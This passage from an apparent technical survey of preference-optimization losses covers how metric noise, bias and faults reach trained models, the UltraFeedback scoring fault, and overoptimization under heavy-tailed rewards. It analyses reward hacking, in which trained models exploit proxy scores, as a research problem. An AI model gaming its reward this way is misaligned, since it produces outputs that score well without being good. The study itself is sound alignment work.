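KTO has no pairs and so no margin. For a single output y, let s be log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The reference point z₀ is KTO's KL-based baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the value of an output as

v = λ_D × σ(β(s − z₀)) if y is desirable
v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − s)) if y is undesirable

The loss is λ_D − v for a desirable output and λ_U − v for an undesirable one. Both weights are normally 1, but developers can change them when one label is much more common than the other.

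Computing z₀ exactly would require fresh samples from the model throughout training. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's output, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched outputs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Training treats this estimate as a constant at each step. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased.

The function σ flattens at both ends, so the value saturates. Let u be β(s − z₀), the output's distance from the reference point. The gradient for a desirable output is

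gradient = −λ_D × β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)) × ∇ log π(y)

For an undesirable output, the sign reverses and λ_U replaces λ_D. The product σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)) peaks at 0.25 when u is 0 and shrinks as u moves away from 0 in either direction. The table compares it with the corresponding weights in DPO and IPO, omitting constant factors. Negative values in the first column mean that the current model contradicts the label.

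| Margin, or u for a desirable output | DPO weight | IPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 5.5 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 2.5 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −1.5 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −4.5 | 0.007 |

The three methods differ most when the model's implicit rewards strongly contradict a label. In that case, DPO's weight on the example approaches its maximum, IPO's keeps growing, and KTO's nearly vanishes. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an output's contribution to the KTO gradient goes to zero as its implicit reward goes to plus or minus infinity, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

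"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" argues that if an output has a desirable label but a very negative implicit reward, the label may be wrong, and ignoring the output keeps the model from fitting noise. The paper warns that KTO may also ignore outputs that are hard to learn but necessary, and so underfit. It suggests using a lower beta and more passes over the data to counter this.

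KTO's protection against wrong labels is limited. At the start of training, every log-ratio is 0, so correct and incorrect labels have the same weight of 0.25. KTO can discount a wrong label only after other examples have moved the model far in the opposite direction. This could happen with isolated random errors. It is less likely when a metric consistently favors, say, longer outputs, because the wrong labels then reinforce one another and the model learns to fit them.

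KTO doesn't set a finite target either. The gradient on a desirable output shrinks as its implicit reward grows, but unlike IPO's, it never changes sign. The distance from the reference point doesn't measure quality, since two desirable outputs with metric scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same loss if their log-ratios are equal.

The shape of the loss strongly affects what a model learns from the same labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained one model on UltraFeedback with several versions of KTO. Replacing the saturating value function with a logarithmic one like DPO's lowered accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 53.5% to 42.5%. Removing the reference point lowered it to 49.5%. With a linear value function, accuracy on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. None of these versions used the score gaps, so the results don't show that saturation compensates for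 losing them.

### Probabilities that pair losses leave undetermined

DPO and IPO constrain the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the number cancels in the margin. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as one equation with two unknown probabilities, which has a line of equally good solutions.

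*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a small example. A prompt has three possible outputs, y1, y2 and y3, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The data contain two labels, y1 over y2 and y2 over y1, and no comparison with y3. The two labels cancel, so the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is 0, which makes y1 and y2 equally probable.

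The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) all satisfy this condition and have exactly the same loss. The probabilities (0, 0, 1), which put everything on an output that was never compared with the others, satisfy it only in the limit because the log-ratios are undefined at zero.

A KL penalty computed over all three outputs would distinguish these solutions. The divergence from the reference model is 0 for equal thirds, 0.41 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.10 for (0, 0, 1). DPO's derivation starts from this penalty, but its loss uses log-ratios only for outputs in the data, so it doesn't measure changes in y3's probability.

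The problem doesn't require the two contradictory labels, which a deterministic metric would never produce. Suppose the metric only produces the label y1 over y2. The probabilities (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) and (0.01, 0.001, 0.989) both make y1 ten times as probable as y2, so they have the same DPO loss, even though the probability of the chosen output has fallen from 0.33 to 0.01 in the second case. IPO has the same problem. It sets a target for the ratio, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that infinitely many models meet the target when some outputs never appear in a comparison. Their proof that IPO has a single best solution assumes that the sampling distribution covers every output the reference model can produce, which no preference dataset does for a language model.

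The loss function permits all of these outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the path training takes. Guo and colleagues argue that probabilities tend to fall. After pretraining, both outputs of a pair are far more probable than random text, so both can fall a long way as the model forgets. Once the margin is wide enough, the pair's weight is close to zero and almost nothing pushes the chosen output's probability back up. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected output's probability approaches zero, whatever the chosen output's probability. If both decline, the lost probability must go to outputs outside the pair.

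*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyzes DPO in a deliberately simple model that ignores word order. In this model, DPO moves probability from the chosen output to sequences made up only of the tokens whose counts differ most between the two outputs. If the chosen answer contains "please" two more times than the rejected one, and no other word's count differs by as much, the model moves toward repeating "please". Real language models take word order and context into account, so this illustrates a tendency and doesn't predict what they would write.

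*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also reports an experiment with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. The network learned to imitate a preferred sequence, then trained on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and a third loss function all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data and made both sequences in the pair less probable.

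A falling probability is not in itself evidence of damage. The log-ratio averaged over samples from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Candidates in a metric pipeline often come from the reference model, and their log-ratios must then fall on average if the model changes at all. The concern is where the probability goes, which the margin doesn't show. Wills and colleagues make the same distinction. A positive margin shows that the probability ratio moved toward the preferred output, but both outputs may have become less probable, so it doesn't establish that the model generates better outputs.

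Guo and colleagues propose a partial fix. Part of the loss doesn't depend on labels, so it can also cover unlabeled outputs. They group all of these into a single artificial "hyper response", whose probability is whatever the labeled outputs leave over, and include it in this part of the loss. The loss then changes when probability shifts to outputs outside the data, but it doesn't distinguish good unlabeled outputs from bad ones.

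### When pair counts replace magnitude

The examples so far have let a model set each output's probability freely. A real model can't do this, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and output. Making one output more probable also changes the probabilities of others, and different pairs can require conflicting changes to the same parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the result of training can then depend on how many times each pair occurs.

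Their example has three outputs with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes output 1 more probable and output 2 less probable, so the model can't raise both relative to output 3. Training starts at θ = 0, where each output has a probability of 1/3 and the expected reward is 1.0. Since output 2 has the highest reward, θ should fall.

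The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so output 2 beats output 1 in 73% of comparisons, output 1 beats output 3 in 73%, and output 2 beats output 3 in 88%. With beta at 1, the initial effect of each comparison on θ is easy to calculate:

- Each comparison of outputs 1 and 3 pulls θ up by 0.23, the difference between 73% and the 50% that the model starts with.
- Each comparison of outputs 1 and 2 pulls θ down by 0.46, twice as much, because θ moves these outputs in opposite directions.
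- Each comparison of outputs 2 and 3 pulls θ down by 0.38.

Suppose the data contain 5 comparisons of outputs 1 and 2, 5 of outputs 2 and 3, and 50 of outputs 1 and 3. The upward pull is 11.6 and the downward pull is 4.2, so θ rises and settles at 0.40, where the probabilities are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. Output 2, the best one, has become the least probable, and the expected reward has fallen to 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the upward pull is 2.3 and the downward pull is 8.4, so θ falls and settles at −0.43, and the expected reward rises to 1.17.

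| Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Method | θ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.969 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 |

The two halves of the table have the same rewards and differ only in the counts. With 5 comparisons for each of the other two pairs, the direction reverses once outputs 1 and 3 are compared more than 18 times. IPO moves less in either direction, so it does less harm with the unbalanced counts and less good with the balanced ones. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each output's implicit reward during training. The offset absorbs the part of the true reward that the model can't represent.

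More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities. Two-stage RLHF would avoid the loss if its reward model were accurate, because RLHF weights outputs by their rewards and by how often the model produces them, regardless of the pair counts.

Labels from a deterministic metric make the swings larger. If output 2 always wins and output 3 always loses, the same calculation gives an expected reward of about 0.85 for the unbalanced counts and 1.31 for the balanced ones. The size of the rewards no longer affects training, so raising output 2's reward from 2 to 10 would change neither the labels nor the trained model. With the unbalanced counts, the expected reward would then fall from 3.67 to about 1.48.

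In a metric pipeline, the selection rule determines how many preference pairs each prompt contributes. With a minimum gap of 0.05, for example, prompt A contributes three pairs and prompt B contributes none. Such rules therefore also determine how much each difference between outputs counts in training, even when they seem to be for cleaning the data.

A model with one parameter and three outputs is an extreme case, and the theory behind it holds only when the model stays close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This order fits their explanation, but AuxDPO's change to the loss could help for other reasons, and the experiment didn't vary the pair counts.

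## How errors in the metric reach the trained model

A metric can rank two outputs wrongly because of noise, bias or a fault. Metric noise is random error, as when a language model used as a judge gives the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Metric bias is systematic error, as when a scorer of radiology reports favors longer ones. A fault is a mistake in the scoring code or the stored data, as when a script turns a score of 1 into a 10.

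Any of these can put the worse output in the "chosen" column, and the stored pair looks the same in each case. Later stages affect these errors differently. Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest removes most of the reversals caused by noise, but it favors candidates whose extreme scores come from faults in the metric. Training then averages out unrelated errors, while the model learns the ones that repeat.

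### How often noise reverses a label

Suppose one output is truly better than another by D, measured on the metric's scale, and the metric adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s to each score. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of s√2. The metric reverses the label when that difference outweighs D:

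P(reversed label) = Φ(−D / (s√2))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The chance of a reversed label is about 24% when D equals s, and 0.2% when D is four times s. If s is 0.01, a true gap of 0.007, like the one in prompt B's scores, gives a reversed label 31% of the time. A true gap of 0.51, like the one in prompt A's scores, practically never does.

A KTO label depends on one noisy score instead of two. An output whose true score is s away from the threshold gets the wrong label 16% of the time. But KTO normally labels every candidate, including those close to the threshold, whereas a pairing rule can skip pairs with similar scores.

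Developers see only the observed gap, which tends to be larger than the true one. If the candidates' true quality also varies normally with standard deviation s, quality and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores. On average, half of any observed gap G is then error, and the chance that the order is wrong is Φ(−G / (2s)). This is 31% for a gap of s, 16% for 2s and 0.6% for 5s. A minimum gap such as the 0.05 used by Vajda and colleagues protects against noise only if it is large compared with s. Developers can estimate s for a judge by scoring the same outputs repeatedly.

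### What picking extremes does to each error

If quality and noise each have standard deviation s, two candidates drawn at random get a reversed label 25% of the time. Pairing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates with the lowest-scoring reduces this to about 1%. The highest of 16 normally distributed values lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies equally far below it. The observed scores have a standard deviation of s√2, so the expected observed gap is 2 × 1.77 × 1.41s, or about 5.0s. The expected true gap is half of that, about 2.5s.

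Selection thus makes the order more reliable but the score gap less reliable. Dropping the gap helps somewhat in this setting, because a method that used it uncorrected would learn a difference twice as large as the real one.

The same arithmetic gives a worse result for bias. If the random error is replaced by a bonus for length that is unrelated to quality but varies just as much, the best and worst of 16 differ by about 2.5 units in quality and 2.5 units in the length bonus. The order is still right in about 99% of pairs, but the chosen outputs are consistently longer, so a model can learn from them to write longer outputs. Checking whether people agree with the labels would not reveal this bias, because almost all the labels are correct.

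Rare, large errors also behave differently from normal noise. If a fault gives 1% of outputs the highest possible score, at least one such output appears in about 4% of prompts with four candidates and about 15% of prompts with 16. The rule that takes the highest score picks a faulty output nearly every time one is present.

### Why random flips limit the margin

Suppose the metric labels the same pair many times and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A share 1 − e of the labels then favors the better output. By the same balance of opposing pulls that applies when people disagree, the ideal DPO margin is

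m = log((1 − e) / e)

For normally distributed noise, the true gap determines e and therefore the margin:

| True gap | Reversed labels | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 36% | 0.57 |
| s | 24% | 1.15 |
| 2s | 8% | 2.46 |
| 4s | 0.2% | 6.06 |
| Any gap, no noise | 0% | Infinite |

Independent label flips act like a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. They also restore some of the information about magnitude that the conversion to preferences discards, because pairs with a wider true gap flip less often and DPO learns a wider margin for them. DPO can therefore learn more about the size of differences from a noisy metric than from a perfectly consistent one.

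In practice, this rarely helps. A learned scorer such as CometKiwi or UTMOS normally repeats its errors, so the ideal margin is again infinite, and in the wrong direction for any pair the scorer ranks incorrectly. A language-model judge may vary between runs, but if the pipeline queries it once and stores the answer, every pass through the data uses that same answer.

Errors on different pairs could still cancel, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them, but only if the errors are unrelated. Learned scorers tend to treat similar texts similarly, so if one underrates answers that contain tables, it probably does so across thousands of prompts. The errors may look random to someone who inspects only a few pairs, but the model can learn to avoid tables because the errors are predictable from the text.

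### Losses that correct for noise

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyzed two ways to adjust the DPO loss when a known share e of labels is wrong. Write L for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L′ for the loss on the opposite label. Conservative DPO, an earlier proposal, mixes the two:

conservative loss = (1 − e) × L + e × L′

Robust DPO, their own method, subtracts the opposite loss and rescales:

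robust loss = ((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

If labels flip at random at exactly rate e, the robust loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the correct labels, because the L′ terms from correct and flipped labels cancel.

The two losses pull in opposite directions. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO lowers the weight on every pair by e, while robust DPO raises it by e / (1 − 2e). At a flip rate of 24%, the weights are:

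| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.19 | 0.51 |

Conservative DPO widens the margin of a consistently labeled pair up to 1.15 and narrows it beyond that point. It therefore gives DPO a finite target, as IPO does, even when the labels never vary. Robust DPO keeps widening the margin because its weight never falls below 0.46, and it relies on flipped labels elsewhere in the data to offset this. If a deterministic metric produces no flipped labels, the robust loss increases the margin even more strongly than ordinary DPO does.

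Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a pipeline similar to those that use automated metrics. A GPT-2 model wrote four continuations of each movie review, and a sentiment classifier scored them. The researchers selected 10,000 training pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. Robust DPO scored 0.99, matching DPO trained on the uncorrupted labels.

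Conservative DPO probably did badly because it shrinks a margin that conflicting labels have already shrunk. With 40% of labels reversed, DPO's ideal margin is only 0.41, and conservative DPO cuts it to 0.08. On a dialogue task with an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

According to the theory, robust DPO at a flip rate of e needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many examples as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 3.7 times as many at a flip rate of 24% and 25 times as many at 40%.

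It also depends on two assumptions that metrics often violate. The first is that developers know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out data, but held-out labels from the same metric contain the same bias, so they can't show how often the metric is wrong. The second is that every label is equally likely to flip, whatever the outputs look like.

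A small calculation shows what happens when that second assumption fails. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, so the longer output is better in half of all pairs. The metric labels all of those correctly. When the shorter output is better, however, the metric wrongly picks the longer one 40% of the time. Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the longer output wins in 70% of pairs. Now take a model that can respond only to which output is longer. The correct margin for length is 0, but the losses give:

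- 0.85 for DPO;
- 0.49 for conservative DPO with e set to 20%;
- 1.61 for robust DPO with e set to 20%.

Robust DPO nearly doubles the length bias even though it is given the correct overall error rate. Its formula treats the 70–30 split as a noisy version of an 83–17 split and trains the model toward the stronger preference. Conservative DPO weakens the bias, but it would weaken a sound preference just as much. Neither method can remove the error without information about which labels are wrong.

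### How much random noise training can absorb

Preference training can generalize fairly well when the noise really is independent. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Their theory covers a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than assuming that training runs until the loss can fall no further. They measured how often a trained model's margin has the wrong sign on new, correctly labeled pairs.

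The effect of flipped labels depends on how far apart the two kinds of example lie in the model's internal representations and how tightly each kind clusters. If they are well separated, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate is close to 50%. The gap between that point and 50% shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of examples. If the two kinds overlap, accuracy starts to fall at a much lower flip rate, and the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. This is the same factor as for robust DPO. Near a flip rate of 50%, accuracy falls almost linearly to chance.

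Im and Li checked this by training Llama models on statements about two behaviors, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the average representations of the two sides was 18.3 for willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 for desire to remove safety precautions. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the first behavior. An instruction-tuned version separated the examples more widely and tolerated more noise, and a smaller model did worse on both.

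This helps explain why noisy synthetic preferences can still produce useful models. Near-ties work less well, because the outputs are similar and the metric reverses their order more often. Requiring a minimum score gap helps with both problems. But the experiments used simple judgments about behaviors and tested only the ordering of pairs.

Im and Li expect their result to hold when flip rates vary between examples, with the average rate in place of e. That is reasonable when the variation is unrelated to the content. In the length example, the average rate was only 20%, but all the errors favored longer outputs, so more data would not cancel them.

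### Errors on outputs that the data barely cover

An average flip rate is also a poor guide to how errors affect outputs that appear only once or twice. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking that can arise when an output is rare in the data. In Type I, a poor output happens to win its few comparisons, and training makes it much more probable. In Type II, a good output happens to lose its few comparisons, and training suppresses it, even if the starting model already produced it often.

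In the Type I example, two of the three possible outputs are good and the third, C, is poor. The data contain many comparisons between the good outputs but only one that includes C. If C's reward is 1 lower than its opponent's, C still has a 27% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. If C wins, DPO widens the margin in its favor, and no other comparison corrects the mistake.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, in such cases, DPO and IPO have at least about a 10% chance of producing a model whose reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds for every strength of the KL penalty. For Type II, they construct a case in which the starting model is already the best available, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability. For IPO, they prove this only for a limited range of penalties.

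Staying close to the reference model doesn't prevent either problem, because the reference model can give a fair probability to outputs that the data cover poorly. If C is one of them, raising its probability further may add little KL divergence. The KL penalty can also hold the model back from outputs that the data cover well but the reference model rarely produces.

The proofs assume that labels vary at random, as human choices do. A fixed metric's errors aren't random, but a wrong score on an unusual output has much the same effect as a lucky win if few other pairs contradict it. Sampling candidates from the model being trained helps, because common outputs then appear often in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian deliberately allow data from other models, which many developers use. Even with a model's own candidates, keeping only the best and worst of 16 leaves the other 14 unlabeled.

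The proposed remedy, POWER-DL, has two parts. The first protects against Type I reward hacking by replacing the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term and combining this with a pessimistic estimate of reward. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over many outputs and can weight each output differently. The second part protects against Type II by updating the labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually lose their influence. POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat responses. The combination works better overall on these benchmarks, but they don't measure how much of the gain comes from avoiding either type of reward hacking.

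### Wrongly recorded scores in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback shows how a simple data error can reach a trained model. GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. It also gave each response a critique and an overall score. Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, was trained with DPO on preference pairs whose chosen responses were selected using the overall scores.

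In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes software for checking and labeling data, sorted the chosen responses by score and read some of those at the top. Many had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Argilla soon found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

dvsrepo (2023) described the likely mechanism in the company's bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*: responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one, often 10. A colleague searched for more cases by running a sentiment classifier on the critiques and found about 1,800 responses with a score of 10 and a negative critique. That total is an estimate because the classifier made mistakes. For example, it rated as 99% positive a complaint that the response contained no output.

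About 2,000 cases amount to roughly 3% of UltraFeedback's prompts. If each affected prompt has one faulty response, fewer than 1% of all responses have a wrong score, but they make up about 3% of the chosen responses, because a score of 10 always wins or ties. The errors are also severe, because the chosen response in these pairs is one of the worst. Filtering by a minimum score gap or a minimum chosen score would not remove them. Once the scores and critiques are discarded, the pair contains no sign of the fault.

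The effect on trained models is less clear. Argilla built new pairs from the average of the four separate ratings instead of just correcting the faulty scores, and this changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. The fault affected only about 3% of prompts, so most of the change must come from the difference between an overall score and an average of ratings, although GPT-4 produced both.

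The company then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the preference data were the only difference between Notus and Zephyr:

| Benchmark | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| GSM8K, math (%) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| Average of seven academic tests (%) | 52.15 | 52.89 |

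The differences are small and mixed, even though half of the chosen responses changed. They don't show how much damage the faulty scores did, because the comparison also changed the scoring rule. Training on the original overall scores with only the faulty ones corrected would have isolated the effect. Argilla described the choice between corrected overall scores and averaged ratings as an open question.

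Averaging also has problems. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that a single chosen-or-rejected label forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. Even a score recorded without error can reflect a choice that other developers would not make.

### How reliable stored preferences are

Argilla found the fault by reading examples. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open preference datasets automatically. They scored every chosen and rejected response with FsfairX, a reward model not used for the original labels, and checked whether the chosen response scored higher.

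For four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, FsfairX's ranking matched the stored order in only 70–80% of pairs. A second reward model gave similar results. In some UltraFeedback pairs, both responses have the same GPT-4 score, so their order is arbitrary. HelpSteer, whose ratings come from people, was in the same range, and many of its pairs had nearly equal rewards. Human ratings therefore don't guarantee a clear order once developers average them and turn them into pairs.

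The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer disagreements. Its creator made most of the rejected programs by inserting bugs into working ones, so the correct order doesn't depend on a score.

FsfairX makes mistakes too, so the disagreements don't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. If the stored labels and FsfairX were equally accurate and their errors independent, a disagreement rate of 25% would imply that each is wrong about 15% of the time. If they share biases, the true error rate could be higher, because the audit can't detect a mistake that both make.

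Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from the five. For the first version, they kept only pairs whose order agreed with FsfairX, and also filtered by prompt quality and the reward of the chosen response. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on this version averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, only slightly above the 53.96 it averaged with the best original dataset. Adding 17,000 math and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs for information seeking and reasoning raised the average to 56.04. The final dataset was still 30% smaller than the best original one.

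Removing pairs with a doubtful order therefore explains little of the gain on its own, and the mix of tasks seems to have mattered more. This fits the evidence that training can tolerate scattered errors. It doesn't show that training can tolerate errors that FsfairX shares with the original labels, because the filter keeps those pairs.

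## Whether discarding magnitude reduces overoptimization

A metric can score a worse output above a better one, or it can greatly exaggerate the difference between two outputs. Synthetic preferences keep the ranking errors but remove the exaggeration, which is the main reason to expect them to limit overoptimization. Suppose good outputs score about 1 and a broken one scores 1,000. Training a model to raise its average score strongly favors the broken output, whereas a preference label records only that the broken output scored higher.

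### Extreme scores

The damage extreme scores can do depends on how quickly they become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a proxy score that equals true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

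If scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero. It does this by rarely producing outputs with extremely high scores. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, so the reference model scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A model that does so 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A model that scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains just as much, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the corresponding KL divergences would be about 5,000 and 5 million.

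When the error in the score is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a model can have a very high average score and still be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that it doesn't happen when error and quality are independent and both light-tailed. In that case, if quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

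The reward models tested looked light-tailed. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat. A smaller reward model gave similar results on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

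Reward models often look light-tailed, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails artificially in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They raised each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, a change that preserves the order of outputs. With a power of 8, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, to measure true quality. As the trained model moved away from its reference model, the proxy score generally kept rising, but the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed.

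All versions of the proxy rank outputs identically, so they would produce the same synthetic preferences. Converting scores to preferences would therefore have removed this distortion completely. But Zhang and colleagues introduced the distortion themselves, and they don't claim that the original proxy had heavy tails.

IPO trades win rate against KL divergence, and a win rate can't take extreme values because it lies between 0 and 1. If the opponents are sampled from the reference model, the win rates of that model's own outputs are spread evenly over this range. With beta at 0.1, the optimal model under IPO's objective then makes the top-ranked output about 10 times as probable as the reference model does. An exploit that the reference model produces once in a billion outputs would rise to once in 100 million, however high its score. DPO lacks this protection because it works in log-odds,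 which grow without limit as the win rate approaches 1.

A bounded reward also has a drawback when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a model that trades stocks. Profits are naturally heavy-tailed, and if developers cap them in the reward, it gives the model no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### When order is more reliable than size

Discarding magnitude could also help if the size of a difference is mostly noise. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, studied comparisons that have both a direction and a strength, such as "somewhat prefer A" or "strongly prefer B". They recorded each answer as a whole number k from −K to K and excluded zero, so ties can't occur. In their model, the probability of answer k is proportional to

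exp(φ(sign(k) × γ) + ψ(k))

Here γ is the true difference between the items, φ is an increasing function, and ψ depends only on the strength of the answer. By assumption, then, the true difference affects which item wins but not how strongly people prefer it, so an answer's strength adds no information about the true difference once its direction is known.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of ranking items, adding up people's answers and adding up only the signs of those answers. Suppose four people compare two items and answer +1, +1, +1 and −5. The answers add up to −2, which favors the second item, while the signs add up to +2, which favors the first. They prove that adding up the signs produces fewer ranking errors once there are enough comparisons, and that its relative advantage keeps growing.

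Suppose each answer favors the better item 60% of the time, with a strength equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. After 100 comparisons, adding up the signed strengths picks the wrong item about 3.3% of the time, while adding up only the signs does so about 2.1% of the time. After 400 comparisons, the error rates are about 0.012% and 0.002%.

They also tested the idea on movie ratings from MovieLens. For each pair of popular movies, they calculated the difference between each user's two ratings, then used 70% of these differences to predict which movie users would prefer in the remaining 30%. The signs of the differences predicted better than their full values, and the advantage tended to appear for pairs with many comparisons. But the test measured only whether the predicted direction was right, which suits a method that uses only signs.

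The theorem assumes that strength carries no information about the true difference. If each answer instead equals the true difference plus normally distributed noise, adding up the answers works better than counting their signs. For small differences, counting signs needs about 57% more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. Metric scores may be closer to this case, because a wide score gap usually makes a reversed label less likely.

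The theorem also requires many independent comparisons of the same items, which most metric pipelines don't provide. With one comparison per pair, the sign of the difference and the full difference always give the same winner, so discarding the magnitude can't make that label more accurate.

Asking a judge to rank answers is different from discarding the size of existing scores and keeping only their order. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a language model judged several answers to a prompt, either one at a time or by ranking them all together. Across repeated runs, rewards based on the joint rankings had 37.6% less variance than those based on separate judgments. When ranking jointly, the model saw the alternatives and applied one standard to all of them. Developers wouldn't get that benefit by sorting scores that a judge had assigned separately.

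### Win rates instead of scores in GRPO

The clearest experiments on replacing scores with ranks come from image generation. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that works on groups of outputs sampled from the current model for the same prompt. A metric scores each output, and its advantage is

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

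Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores causes reward hacking. Image metrics often give similar images nearly identical scores, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages, an effect they call "illusory advantage". They instead have a judge model compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its score.

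Take prompts A and B again, where A has one very low score and B's scores are nearly equal. If the win rates come from the same scores, the advantages are:

| Rank | A, from scores | B, from scores | A or B, from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
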